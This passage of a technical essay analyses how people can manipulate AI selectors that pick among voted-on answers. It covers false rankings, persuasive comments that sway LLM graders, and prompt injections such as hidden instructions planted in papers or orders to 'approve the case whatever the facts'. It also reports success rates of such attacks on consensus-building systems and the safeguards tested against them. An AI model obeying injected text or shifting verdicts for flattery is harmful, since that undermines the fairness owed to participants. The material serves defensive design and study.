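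In the running example, honest reports give the permitted set {a, c}. Suppose the model samples at a temperature of 1 and gives both drafts the same score, so each has a 0.5 chance of being picked. Person 1 still ranks the drafts honestly but adds a comment that raises a's score by 1. The permitted set stays the same, but the chance of a rises to exp(1) / (exp(1) + 1), or about 0.73. Person 1's expected utility rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and the chance of person 3's favorite, c, falls to 0.27.

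Person 1 can also combine a comment with the false ranking that puts b first. The table gives person 1's expected utility in each case, at the usual values of 1, 0.9 and 0.

| Effect of person 1's comment | Honest ranking, set {a, c} | b ranked first, set {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 0.500 | 0.633 |
| Raises a's score by 1 | 0.731 | 0.767 |
| Lowers c's score by 1 | 0.731 | 0.802 |

A comment reduces the gain from the false ranking but doesn't remove it. Person 1 does best by ranking b first and writing against c, because that comment helps both drafts they like. Only a comment that raised a's score by about 2.2, enough for a to beat c 90 per cent of the time, would remove person 1's reason to misreport the ranking.

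Person 3 can bring the chances back to one half each by writing an equally effective comment in favor of c. Neither participant has then gained, but one who writes nothing is at a disadvantage to one who does. The composite rule therefore gives more influence to people who write well, even if F treats everyone alike.

Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable, since the comment may be true. Social choice theorists usually reserve the word for reporting false rankings. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, applies it to any action that alters a society's aggregate values in the actor's favor, such as giving AI systems adversarial input. Baum adds that some manipulation in this broad sense is good, such as teaching people ethics.

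Gibbard's theorem on game forms covers comments if the model's pick involves no chance, because a participant's action can include both a ranking and a comment. But the theorem does not show how much a comment can influence the pick, which depends on the model.

### How text affects model judges

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether persuasive phrases raise the scores that models give to wrong answers. They added phrases, such as ones that flattered the grader or stressed the writer's effort, to mathematical solutions with deliberate errors, without changing the mathematics. Fourteen models graded the solutions from 0 to 5.

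For four of the models, the paper compares each technique's effect on six sets of problems, which gives 24 comparisons. Appeals to consistency, which suggest that the grader has approved of similar reasoning before, raised the average score in 22 of them, flattery in 16 and appeals to pity in 7. The effects were small. Where scores rose, the average increase was 3.55 per cent for appeals to consistency and 1.21 per cent for flattery. But GPT-4o gave lower scores on all six sets to solutions that claimed majority support.

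Another of their experiments is closer to a selector's task. Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model, compared two solutions to each of 100 problems and could declare a tie. The first solution won 36 per cent of the comparisons, the second won 41 per cent and 23 per cent were ties. Adding an appeal to consistency to the first solution changed these figures to 42, 40.5 and 17.5 per cent. Most of the first solution's net gain therefore came from the share of ties, where the model had rated neither solution clearly better.

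Excluding ties, the odds in favor of the first solution rose by about 18 per cent, or 0.17 on the log scale. In the running example, that shift would raise a's chance from 0.50 to only 0.54. The estimate is rough because it comes from one model and 100 problems, but six of the seven techniques raised the first solution's win rate.

Larger models were not consistently harder to persuade in these tests. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, review other research in which larger models and models that reason before answering were less easily persuaded. The newest judge that Hwang and colleagues tested dates from April 2025, so their figures may not hold for current models.

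Wording can affect a model's choice even when it contains no flattery or appeal. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) identifies ways of framing a claim that make models more likely to adopt a user's incorrect opinion. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that model judges favor responses labeled as coming from an expert or a human, and rarely mention the labels when they explain their verdicts. A participant could put a similar attribution in a comment, and a developer who checked only the model's explanations would probably miss its effect.

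The strongest contrary evidence comes from Chun and Elkins's *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026). They gave eight models decisions with explicit rules, such as whether to approve a mortgage when the applicant's credit score is 672 and the minimum is 680. Some prompts included a vivid story of hardship, and others included neutral text of similar length. The stories made almost no difference to approval rates, with an effect size of 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in similar studies of people.

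In those cases, the rules determined a single correct answer. A selector chooses among several answers the rules allow, so it has no such standard. The result therefore gives more reason to trust a model that applies explicit rules to decide which answers are permitted than one that picks among them. Chun and Elkins restrict their claim to tasks with explicit criteria for correctness.

They also found that seven of the eight models complied when a prompt included a direct instruction to approve the case whatever the facts. Such text is called a prompt injection because it is meant to replace the task the developer set. Attempts to influence AI-assisted peer review this way came to public attention in 2025. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) cites evidence that academics hid statements in their papers to manipulate the reviews that language models generate.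 These cases show that people with a stake in a verdict will try to steer it, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed.

### Systems that turn opinions into group statements

In some systems, the participants' text is the main input. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to find common ground between people who disagree. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it chooses a statement:

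1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how much each participant would agree with each draft, based on that participant's own opinion.
4. The system turns these predictions into one ranking per participant and combines the rankings with a voting rule, such as the Schulze method. It returns the winning statement.
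5. Participants write critiques of the statement, and the system uses them to draft and select a revised one.

In the experiments, the participants themselves also voted. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes groups of about five people who had five minutes to write 10 to 200 words each. The machine then produced four candidate statements, and the Schulze method determined which one went back to the group.

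In the simulated election in steps 3 and 4, unlike an ordinary one, nobody submits a ballot. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, the machine infers people's preferences from free text instead of collecting them directly. A written opinion can therefore have the same effect as a false ranking. In the three-person cycle, for example, person 1 could make b win by writing an opinion from which the model predicted the ballot b-a-c.

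Prediction errors can even give people a reason to write something untrue so that the model predicts their ballot accurately. Tessler and colleagues warn that the model may misread people who struggle to express their views or who belong to underrepresented groups. Someone who knew the model usually mistook their cautious style for opposition could overstate their support to correct for it.

The design does limit how far one participant can steer the pick. The model predicts each ranking from one person's opinion, so a persuasive text should affect only its writer's ballot at this step. Rankings also limit the benefit of exaggeration. Tessler and colleagues note that a system that adds up strengths of preference may be more vulnerable to people who dramatically overstate theirs.

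The drafting step is more exposed to manipulation because one model reads all the opinions together. If one person's text led the model to include the same claim in every draft, the vote could not remove that claim. Participants may also be able to steer the result through their critiques. In the original experiments, the machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but gave minority views too much weight after the critiques. A participant who knew this might present an ordinary objection as a neglected minority view.

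*Habermolt* (2026) describes a related system in which an AI agent represents each participant. The agents can read all the opinions, add candidate statements and rank the whole pool, and the Schulze method selects the winner. One person's text could influence every ballot, because every agent can read it before ranking.

Generative social choice, a framework that Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, also combines language models with voting theory. It produces a slate of statements meant to represent the range of opinions in a group. A language model drafts the statements and predicts how much each participant would support them, so what participants write can affect both steps, as in the Habermas Machine. The framework's guarantees cover how well the slate represents the opinions people submit, not whether those opinions are sincere.

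It is still unclear whether people could gain by misleading the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes sincere input and that its complexity makes the effects of strategic behavior hard to predict. They expect that some participants might learn to manipulate the result through repeated use, and call for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

Gudiño-Rosero tested simpler systems on opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. Seven small language models each wrote a consensus statement directly from a group's opinions, without the simulated election. The test used 62 questions that began with "Should". In each attack, a text designed to steer the model replaced one of the three to six opinions. A classifier then labelled the resulting statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous.

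Attacks in favor of a proposal turned 79.2 per cent of ambiguous statements and 58 per cent of opposing statements into supporting ones. Attacks against it turned 49.2 per cent of ambiguous statements and 35.3 per cent of supporting statements into opposing ones. Direct orders, and claims that agreement was impossible, worked better than emotional appeals or false statistics. With nearly all the models, attacks favoring the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those favoring left-wing pro-independence parties.

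These percentages probably overstate the effect of the wording. Each attack also removed an honest opinion, and in a group that split three to two, one changed opinion is enough to reverse the majority. Some statements might have changed even if an ordinary opinion for the other side had replaced the honest one.

Language models can also distort sincere opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and found that model summaries tend to under-represent minority positions. People who expect this have a reason to make their views sound more common than they are.

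### The case for letting the selector see the context

A selector that uses only the permitted set cannot adapt its choice to the person who asked. If draft a is short and draft c is detailed, and half of users want each kind, it gives users the draft they want half the time. A selector that also uses the request might do so 90 per cent of the time.

Suppose person 1's comment appears in the model's context in every conversation and raises a's score by 1. Users who want the short answer then get it 96 per cent of the time, and those who want the detailed one get it 77 per cent of the time. On average, users get the draft they want 86 per cent of the time, down from 90 but still far above 50. Draft a's overall share of the picks rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Without the requests, the same comment would raise it to 73 per cent, so the comment matters less when the user's request already strongly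 favours one draft.

Suttle and Lillis make a related argument about legal decisions. A fair judge must hear both parties and be open to persuasion, but a judge who always sides with the better advocate is a bad judge. Suttle and Lillis chose questions on which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They had other models write arguments of varying quality for each side, to measure how far a judge model's decision depended on which models argued the case.

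Their questions resemble a choice from a permitted set because more than one answer is defensible. The comparison also suggests that a developer should measure how much the selector responds to a comment's content and how much to its polish. The selector should respond to a comment that reveals a factual error in draft a, but if two comments make the same point and the more polished one has a greater effect, it is responding to the writer's skill. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes a similar balance between responding to people's preferences and resisting manipulation.

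### Safeguards and what they cost

Hwang and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some persuasive techniques, including appeals to consistency and pity, but did little against others. Asking the model to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse, because the persuasive language often became part of the reasoning.

Gudiño-Rosero tested three safeguards on the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B, adding them one after another. The table shows how often the statement's position still changed under attack.

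| Safeguards in place | Statements that changed | What the added step can cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | – |
| A detector deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% | The views of anyone it wrongly flags |
| A model also restates each opinion in a uniform format | 41.6% | Nuance, and accuracy if the restatement is wrong |
| Training also makes the model count positions before it writes | 20.2% | Freedom to depart from the majority for a good reason |

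The detector flagged more than 99 per cent of the attacks and no honest opinions, yet nearly half the statements still changed. The wording of the attacks can hardly explain these changes, because most of the attacks no longer reached the model. More likely, the model was bad at counting who agreed and who disagreed, which would also explain why training it to count brought the largest improvement.

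The full set of safeguards changed about 15 per cent of statements when nobody attacked. Some of those changes may have been corrections, since the original model did not always follow the majority. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that attackers can study any published detector and write texts that evade it, so a detector's success against a fixed collection of attacks may not last.

A stricter safeguard is to show the selector only the permitted answers. Participants' comments then cannot affect the pick directly, and the selector again has the form t(P, F(P)). However, the selector can no longer match the answer to the request. In the example with short and detailed drafts, the share of users who get the draft they want would fall from 90 to 50 per cent.

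An option that gives up less is to show the selector the user's request but withhold the participants' comments. This works well if the users are not the people whose rankings the system collected. If they are, someone who wants draft a can write the request so that draft a seems to suit it. Withholding comments also does not help if participants or their agents wrote the candidate answers, as agents may do in Habermolt, because the answers can contain persuasive text.

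Shuffling the answers before each pick prevents participants from benefiting from their position in the list, but does not reduce the effect of what they write. Giving the answers uniform wording addresses that effect more directly. *FramingQA* (2026) finds that models give inconsistent answers about the same fact when the wording of the question changes, so two versions of the same draft might also have different chances of being picked. But the model that standardizes the wording has to read the original text, so participants may be able to steer that model too. If it rewrites the permitted answers, the system should use the rewritten versions only for the selection and return the original text of the chosen answer, since that is what people ranked.

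A developer who withholds comments from the selector can still use the information in them, for example by showing the comments to the other participants before they rank the drafts. A comment that exposes an error in draft a can then change people's rankings, and through them the permitted set. Participants can still influence the pick through persuasion, but only by persuading people who can judge the comment for themselves.

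## Whether hiding or randomizing the selector blunts misreporting

A developer who keeps participants' comments away from the selector must still decide how much participants may know about how it works. The selector could follow a fixed order that only the operator knows, or the operator could draw an order at random after reports close. If the draw uses a seed, a number that determines every later step, outsiders can repeat it. Another option is random-ballot selection, which draws a participant's ranking instead of an order.

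| Design | What participants know when they report | What they can learn later | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret fixed order | That some order exists | A little more of the order from each published pick | Whether past picks fit a single order, unless the operator discloses it |
| Order drawn after reports close | The odds | The order used, which says nothing about the next draw | That the pick follows from the order, but not that the draw was fair |
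| Draw from a committed seed or public randomness | The odds and the exact procedure | The seed and everything computed from it | Every step from the seed to the pick |
| Random-ballot selection | That every ballot has the same chance | Which ballot came up, if the operator publishes it | That the pick follows from that ballot, and the fairness of the draw if it used a verifiable seed |

The second and third designs give participants the same incentives, and the seed only adds proof that the draw was fair. Random-ballot selection differs in that honesty does not depend on secrecy, provided that F permits every first choice. Even if everyone knew that person 2's ballot would be drawn, person 2 would still do best to report honestly, and nobody else's report would matter. A leak could still do harm, for example by showing outsiders whom to bribe.

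### What a hidden order changes

Suppose participants know that the selector follows a fixed order but don't know which one. Someone who considers all orders equally likely has the same incentives as under a uniform lottery, because each permitted answer comes first among the permitted answers in the same number of orders. Person 1 in the running example therefore still gains 0.133 by putting b first.

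Hiding the order can even make lying more common. If person 1 knew the order, they would lie only if it was b-c-a, and their utility would average 0.65 over the six orders. If the order is hidden and all six seem equally likely, person 1 lies every time and averages 0.633, which is less than 0.02 lower.

This can happen even if person 1 doesn't consider the orders equally likely. The lie gains 0.9 under b-c-a and loses 0.1 under b-a-c, so it raises person 1's expected utility unless they think b-a-c is at least nine times as likely as b-c-a. Brandt and Lederer defend set-level analysis by pointing out that the impossibility theorems assume somebody with the ranking a-b-c would trade {a, c} for {b}, and that perhaps nobody would. But anyone with that ranking who considers all orders equally likely would make the trade if they value b more than the average of a and c.

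Secrecy does deter people who refuse any lie that might leave them worse off. Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, distinguish three standards that a person might apply when unsure which method will produce the result:

- A sure manipulation gives a better result under every method the person considers possible.
- A safe manipulation never gives a worse result and gives a better one under at least one method.
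- An expected manipulation is more likely to give a better result than a worse one.

If all six orders are equally likely, Person 1's lie meets none of the three standards. It gives a better result under one order and a worse result under another, so it is neither sure nor safe. It also fails the third standard, which depends on how often a lie helps, not how much, because better and worse results are equally likely. The lie still raises Person 1's expected utility, because the possible gain is nine times the possible loss.

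Other kinds of caution favor lying. If person 1 wanted to minimize their largest possible regret, they would lie, because their regret could be as high as 0.9 if they were honest but at most 0.1 if they lied.

Some lies pass the safe test even when the tie-break could be any order, as in the earlier plurality and Borda examples. Holliday and Pacuit prove that, with three answers and at least four voters, no lie under Borda's rule is sure to help when any order is possible. A helpful lie can at most make a better answer tie with an old winner or reduce several tied winners to one, and in both cases some order returns the same answer as before. Voters still have enough reason to misreport, however, when a lie might help and cannot hurt.

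### Hiding the voting rule as well

An operator can also leave participants unsure about F itself. Holliday and Pacuit examined 11 voting methods, using Kelly's extension, among others, to compare sets. With three candidates and four voters, at least one voter could gain by lying in 25 per cent of profiles under Borda's rule and in 15 per cent under a version of Nanson's rule. With three candidates and four or more voters, there was no profile in which the same lie helped a voter under both rules.

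With four candidates, this protection can disappear. Suppose one person ranks a-b-c-d, another b-d-c-a, and two rank c-a-b-d. Ten of the 11 methods permit only c. If the first person instead reports b-d-c-a, all ten permit {b, c}. The first person prefers that result, so the misreport helps whichever of the ten the operator has in mind.

Uncertainty can also increase the number of safe lies. With three candidates and seven voters, a safe lie exists in more profiles when voters don't know whether the method is Borda's rule or STV than when they know which it is. A lie that helps under one method may have no effect under the other, in which case the voter can tell it without risking a worse outcome.

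Participants may also infer the hidden method from the fact that the operator hid it. With six voters, leaving them unsure whether the method is Borda's rule or STV allows fewer safe lies than Borda's rule alone but more than STV alone. Holliday and Pacuit point out that a sophisticated voter could therefore infer that the designer intends to use Borda's rule, because secrecy would reduce safe lies only in that case.

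Such uncertainty already exists in practice. Elkind and Erdélyi (2012), in *Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty*, mention university departments that ask graduate students to rank job candidates without telling them how the committee will use the rankings, and conference reviewers who may rank papers before the chair has settled on a method. They ask how hard it is to find a ballot that makes a chosen answer win under every rule on a list. For most of the familiar rules that are easy to manipulate individually, finding such a ballot is still easy when the rules are combined. The manipulator fills the ballot one place at a time, as under a known rule, but accepts an answer for a place only if it stays behind the chosen one under every rule on the list. If only the tie-break is unknown, the chosen answer has to win outright.

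### Pairings announced after the vote

*Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) is an early proposal to delay part of the procedure. It adds an elimination round before an existing voting rule. The operator pairs up the candidates, the majority winner of each pair survives, and the original rule chooses among the survivors. If the number of candidates is odd, one advances without a contest.

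The operator may announce the pairings before voting, draw them at random afterwards, or reveal them in stages while collecting votes. Conitzer and Sandholm show that under all three timings, manipulating plurality, Borda's rule, Maximin or STV is computationally hard in the worst case. Their hardness result is weakest for pairings announced before the vote, stronger for pairings drawn afterwards, and strongest for pairings revealed in stages. When the pairings are drawn after the vote, the manipulator has to calculate the probability that their preferred answer wins under a random pairing, which is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a standard matching problem.

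That result does not show that useful lies are hard to find. In the profiles the proof constructs, the manipulator's ballot does not affect the chosen answer's chances, and the only difficulty is calculating those chances exactly. A manipulator could estimate them well by simulating a few thousand random pairings for each ballot under consideration.

The three-person cycle (a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b) shows how delay affects incentives. Suppose plurality chooses between the two survivors and person 1 considers reporting b-a-c.

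| Pairing | Output if person 1 is honest | Output after the lie | Person 1's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b, c advances | c | b | +0.9 |
| b against c, a advances | a | b | −0.1 |
| a against c, b advances | b | b | 0 |

If the operator announces the pairing first, person 1 lies only in the first case. If the operator draws it afterwards, honesty is worth 0.633 on average and lying 0.9, so person 1 always lies. Drawing the pairing later stops person 1 from basing the decision to lie on the pairing, but that ability was worth only about 0.03.

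### When participants know little about the other ballots

Most of these examples assume that the liar knows how everyone else will vote. An operator who cannot hide the selector can often hide the ballots, and researchers have separately studied how much this protects against misreporting.

Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, study a voter who knows the rule and its tie-break order but only part of the other votes. The voter has a dominating manipulation if some false ballot never gives a worse result than an honest ballot, whatever the unknown votes are, and sometimes gives a better result. A voter who knows nothing about the other votes has no dominating manipulation under Borda's rule or under any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. The same is true of every scoring rule once there are enough other voters (six are enough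 for three answers).

A little information can undo this. A voter who knows the current scores may see that their favorite is too far behind to win, and can then safely vote for a less preferred answer that still has a chance. Knowing only which answer is currently winning usually doesn't give them a safe way to lie.

This test again assumes a person who refuses any risk. Suppose the selector follows the known order b, c, a after the first-choices rule, and person 1 knows nothing about the other two ballots. Putting b first guarantees b. This lie helps in the three of nine combinations of the others' first choices where honesty would give c, and hurts in the one where both others put a first. Because it can hurt, it is not a dominating manipulation, and person 1 passes the test. But if all nine combinations seem equally likely, honesty is worth about 0.61 to person 1 and the lie is worth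 0.9. So not knowing the ballots, like not knowing the order, does not reliably deter a person who accepts some risk.

With a single winner and a fixed tie-break, participants may know only who wins. *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information* reports that the general lesson of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem mostly holds under such limits on information. One exception is the veto rule, under which someone who knows only the winner has no dominating manipulation.

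In 2025, Berzi and colleagues extended this question to permitted sets, for participants who can foresee only the set that an honest report would produce. Such a participant lies if a false ballot sometimes gives a better set and never gives a worse or incomparable one, with sets compared by Kelly's extension. The table covers elections with at least three answers. Negative plurality permits the answers that the fewest participants rank last.

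| Rule | Size of the election | Can a lie succeed with full knowledge? | Can it succeed knowing only the honest set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Plurality | Two or three people | No | No |
| Plurality | Four or more people | Yes | Yes |
| Negative plurality, three answers | People number one more than a multiple of 3 | Yes | No |
| Negative plurality, three answers | Any other number of people | Yes | Yes |
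| Negative plurality, four or more answers | People number less than answers minus one | No | No |
| Negative plurality, four or more answers | At least that many people | Yes | No |

Hiding the ballots therefore does nothing to prevent misreporting under Borda's rule, or under plurality with four or more people. It does protect negative plurality in most elections with four or more answers, but only while the selector is completely unknown. Berzi and colleagues show that this protection can fail under Fishburn's extension, which suits cases where ties are broken by a fixed but secret order.

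For example, suppose six people use negative plurality to choose among four answers. One of them ranks the answers a-b-c-d and knows that an honest report would permit {a, b, c}. The three permitted answers must have the same number of last places, so either each has one and d has three, or d has all six. If this person swaps c and d, c gains a last place and d still has at least two, so the permitted set becomes {a, b}. Under any fixed tie-breaking order, the output either stays the same or changes from c to an answer this person prefers. The lie is therefore safe even if this person doesn't know the order or anyone else's ballot.

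### How a hidden order leaks

A selector that reuses a secret order reveals part of it with every pick. If the permitted set is {a, c} and the selector returns c, then c precedes a in that order. Ten answers have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a pick from a pair at best halves the number that remain, so even someone who could choose the pairs would need at least 22 picks to guarantee identifying the order.

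Nine picks are enough to reveal the order if they happen to compare each answer with the next one. Only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbors comes first, so a participant who just watches pairs come up at random must wait until all nine neighboring pairs have appeared. With 45 possible pairs, that takes about 127 picks on average.

But participants rarely need to know the whole order to decide whether to lie. Suppose person 1 starts out considering all six orders of the three drafts equally likely, then sees the selector pick once from {a, c}. If it picked c, honesty is worth 0 and the lie 0.3, so person 1 does better by lying. If it picked a, honesty is worth 1 and the lie about 0.97, so person 1 does better by being honest.

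Unrestricted access to the selector makes its order much faster to learn. Someone who can submit any list can start with all ten answers, remove the one the selector picks and submit the rest. Repeating this reveals the full order in nine queries. Large permitted sets also help an observer, because a pick from ten answers shows that the chosen one precedes the other nine.

A language model that samples its picks has selection probabilities rather than an order, and participants can estimate them by querying it repeatedly. Person 1 benefits from the lie if the model would pick a from {a, c} less than 90 per cent of the time, assuming fixed weights. If the true figure is 70 per cent, 20 independent queries have only about a 3.5 per cent chance of returning a at least 18 times and so misleading person 1. Participants must reproduce the prompt and the permitted set well enough, which an operator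 can make harder by keeping both private and limiting queries. But a deployed chatbot produces picks for every user, and an operator cannot hide those picks without withdrawing the product.

Drawing a new order for each decision stops this leak. However many times participants query the system, they can learn only the odds, not the next pick, and the operator can publish the odds anyway.

### Committing to a draw in advance

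An operator who draws the order after seeing the reports can discard a draw and try again. Mattei and colleagues note that many elections leave the tie-breaking rule unspecified or ambiguous, which lets the chair choose a convenient one. Random-ballot selection has the same weakness, because a chair who can choose the ballot picks the one closest to their own preferences.

A commit-and-reveal procedure prevents the operator from changing the order once reports are in:

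1. Before reports open, the operator picks a long random number and keeps it secret. The operator publishes the number's hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the number but practically impossible to reverse, along with the exact method for turning the number into an order.
2. Participants submit their rankings. After the deadline, the operator publishes the permitted set and the rankings behind it, without names if necessary.
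3. The operator reveals the secret number.
4. Anyone can check that the number matches the hash, work out the order and confirm the pick.

The operator still knows the order while people are reporting and could tell a friend. Public randomness removes this advantage. NIST, the American standards agency, runs a beacon that publishes an unpredictable random value every minute, and recommends a general procedure for using it. The operator first publishes a statement S that describes the whole operation and names a future time. When the beacon publishes its value R for that time, the operator computes the seed Z = Hash(S‖R), where ‖ joins the two texts end to end, and carries out the operation as described. The procedure also protects an honest operator from being accused of knowing the result in advance.

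For the three drafts, S could number the six possible orders from 0 to 5 and prescribe the order whose number equals the remainder when Z is divided by 6. If order 3 is b-c-a and the remainder is 3, the selector returns c from {a, c}, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The named time must fall after the reporting deadline, or participants could compute the order before they report.

Several parties can each contribute a secret number so that none of them controls the seed, but the last to reveal can work out the result beforehand and refuse to reveal. According to *Random Beacons*, a set of research notes, each refusal gives one bit of influence. If a refusal leads to a fresh draw, a party who favors option a can raise that option's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4. The notes also describe grinding, an attack in which someone tries inputs until one gives a favorable output. An operator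 who could still edit S after seeing R would need only two attempts on average to get a from {a, c}.

A doctoral thesis by Choi addresses refusals to reveal a number with a "commit-reveal-recover" protocol. Its commitments let the other participants recover a withheld number after a delay, so refusing no longer stops the draw. A public beacon avoids this problem, but participants must trust whoever runs it.

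School admissions show how such a draw might work in public. According to Rooted Schools' *how the lottery works*, applications close on 28 February 2027, the lottery takes place on 1 March, and applying early gives no advantage. Each school's board sets its priority groups, such as siblings of current pupils, and random numbers alone decide the order within each group. Families who miss out can follow their position on the waitlist.

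A school could make a draw like this one fully checkable in two steps. Before the deadline, it would publicly name a beacon value for 1 March and explain how to turn that value into each applicant's number. After the deadline, it would publish a list of anonymous application codes and their priority groups. Each family could then compute its own place in the order, and a journalist or a rejected applicant's lawyer could compute it too.

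### Secrecy against the ability to check

A committed draw keeps the order secret until reports close and then lets people check the pick, so secrecy and checking are compatible for a single decision. They still conflict if the operator wants to reuse the selector, because publishing a secret fixed order lets people verify past picks but also lets them predict the next one. The operator could show the order to an auditor in confidence, but participants would then have to trust the auditor.

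Holliday and Pacuit see an advantage in hiding a deterministic method over holding a lottery. After the vote, the designer can reveal the method and use the ballots to explain why one answer won, whereas the only explanation for a lottery's result is chance. They add that the chair must fix the method before seeing the votes. The advantage holds when every method on the list is reasonable. It is much smaller for a secret order of answers, because saying that answer b came first on a hidden list explains the result no better than saying it was drawn at random.

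Hiding the draw can also cause problems unrelated to checking. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (2025) compares showing students their lottery numbers before they apply with hiding them. In one setting it analyzes, every student gets a place when the numbers are visible, but when they are hidden, too many students may apply to the same schools, leaving some without a place while seats elsewhere stay empty. The analogy with a shared output is loose, since each student receives a separate seat, but the result shows that acting on knowledge of a lottery does not always harm the group.

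A pick is harder to check when a language model makes it. An operator can publish a hash of the model, the prompt and the sampling seed, and later let an auditor run the model again. But small rounding differences between runs may produce a different pick from the same inputs, so the auditor can't tell an honest operator from a dishonest one. Publishing the hash also doesn't stop participants from learning which outputs the model tends to pick, since the same model keeps answering queries. A short program that draws from the permitted set avoids both problems.

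In a deployed system, one round of reports may govern millions of replies. The program could draw separately for each reply by adding the reply's number to the text it hashes, or it could draw one order and use it throughout. A single order is easier to explain, but it becomes public as soon as the system is in use. If participants may revise their rankings later, the operator has to draw a new order after each revision deadline, or person 1 will know when to put b first.

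## How much is left to the selector, and whether anyone exploits it

Even a biased or predictable selector can do little harm if the permitted set nearly always contains a single answer, but the selector decides most outcomes if the set usually contains many. A designer would like a rule that keeps reports honest and sets small. Brandt and colleagues prove that such a rule is hard to find when people may be indifferent between answers.

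### What indifference does to permitted sets

Their three theorems concern rules that pass Kelly's test when ballots may contain ties. In this setting, an answer x dominates y if at least one person prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x.

One theorem is about rank-based rules, which consider only the places that each answer occupies on the ballots. Plurality, Borda's rule and the first-choices rule all work this way. With at least four answers and three people, every rank-based rule that passes Kelly's test sometimes permits a dominated answer. The proof begins with profiles like these:

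| Profile | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Dominated by a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b, then c and d | c and d, then a and b | a, then the rest | b |
| 2 | a and c, then b and d | b and d, then a and c | a, then the rest | c |
| 3 | a and d, then b and c | b and c, then a and d | a, then the rest | d |

In all three profiles, each answer is joint first for one of the first two people and joint last for the other. A rank-based rule therefore returns the same set for each profile. If the rule never permits a dominated answer, that set must be {a}, even though person 2 always ranks answer a joint last.

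The rest of the proof shows that a rule that can leave out all of one person's favorites leads to a contradiction. Under such a rule, the other participants can force any answer they agree on. Brandt and colleagues start with a profile in which everyone but one person ranks answer a alone at the top, then change the ballots step by step. Kelly's test and the rank-based condition together keep a as the only permitted answer throughout. At the end, one person prefers b to a and everyone else ranks the two level at the top, so b dominates the only permitted answer. The first-choices rule avoids this contradiction because it permits dominated answers. In profile 1, it permits all four answers, including b.

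Other rules, such as the Pareto rule, use only pairwise support, the number of people who prefer x to y for each pair of answers. With three or more answers, a rule of this kind that passes Kelly's test and never permits a dominated answer must always permit at least one favorite of every participant. If it could leave out all of one person's favorites, everyone else could together force an answer. The proof then shows that a group with one fewer member could do the same, and so on until half the participants are enough. Two opposing halves could then force different answers, which is impossible.

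When everyone has a single favorite, such a rule must permit everything that the first-choices rule permits. The permitted set can be smaller if people have several favorites each, because one answer may satisfy many people.

The remaining theorem applies whatever information the rule uses. It concerns the Condorcet loser, an answer that loses to every other answer in a pairwise majority vote. Suppose there are at least three answers and four people, and each answer is the only permitted one at some profile. If the rule passes Kelly's test, it sometimes permits a Condorcet loser.

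To exclude Condorcet losers, a rule must let any majority with identical ballots block the answer it ranks last. Brandt and colleagues show that, under Kelly's test, a group that can always block its last choice can also make its favorite the only permitted answer. They then derive a contradiction when four people are split evenly between a and b, because the rule must permit only a and also only b. A designer can avoid the contradiction by permitting everything except the Condorcet loser, but with ten answers the selector would still have nine or ten to choose from.

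Making the rule return a lottery does not help either, because the same theorems hold if "permits" means "gives some chance of winning".

These results don't show that every fair rule needs large sets. Brandt and colleagues construct a rule that treats everyone alike, passes Kelly's test, never permits a dominated answer and can overrule a lone dissenter. The rule is not rank-based and doesn't depend on pairwise support alone. They leave open how small the sets of such rules can be in general.

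All three theorems also fail when rankings are strict. One of the paper's counterexamples is a rule that returns the unanimous favorite if there is one, and otherwise the answers with the most and second most first places. If 50 people rank a first, 30 rank b first and 20 rank c first, the rule permits only a and b. It passes Kelly's test with strict rankings and usually leaves the selector at most two answers to choose from.

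But this rule can leave out somebody's first choice, as it does with c here, so by the earlier consequence of Gibbard's theorem, no selector can make the composite rule strategy-proof. The rule returns small sets, but it protects honest reporting only when people know nothing about the selector.

### How often rules leave a choice

The size of the set depends on the rule, the number of people and the number of answers. The table gives calculated values for three people when every strict ranking is equally likely, an assumption known as impartial culture.

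| Rule | 3 answers | 10 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, chance of a tie | 22% | 72% | 99.7% |
| First-choices rule, average number permitted | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Pareto rule, average number permitted | 2.4 | 5.1 | 29 |
| Condorcet rule, chance that nothing beats every rival | 6% | about 32% | about 91% |
| Condorcet rule, average number permitted | 1.1 | about 4 | about 900 |

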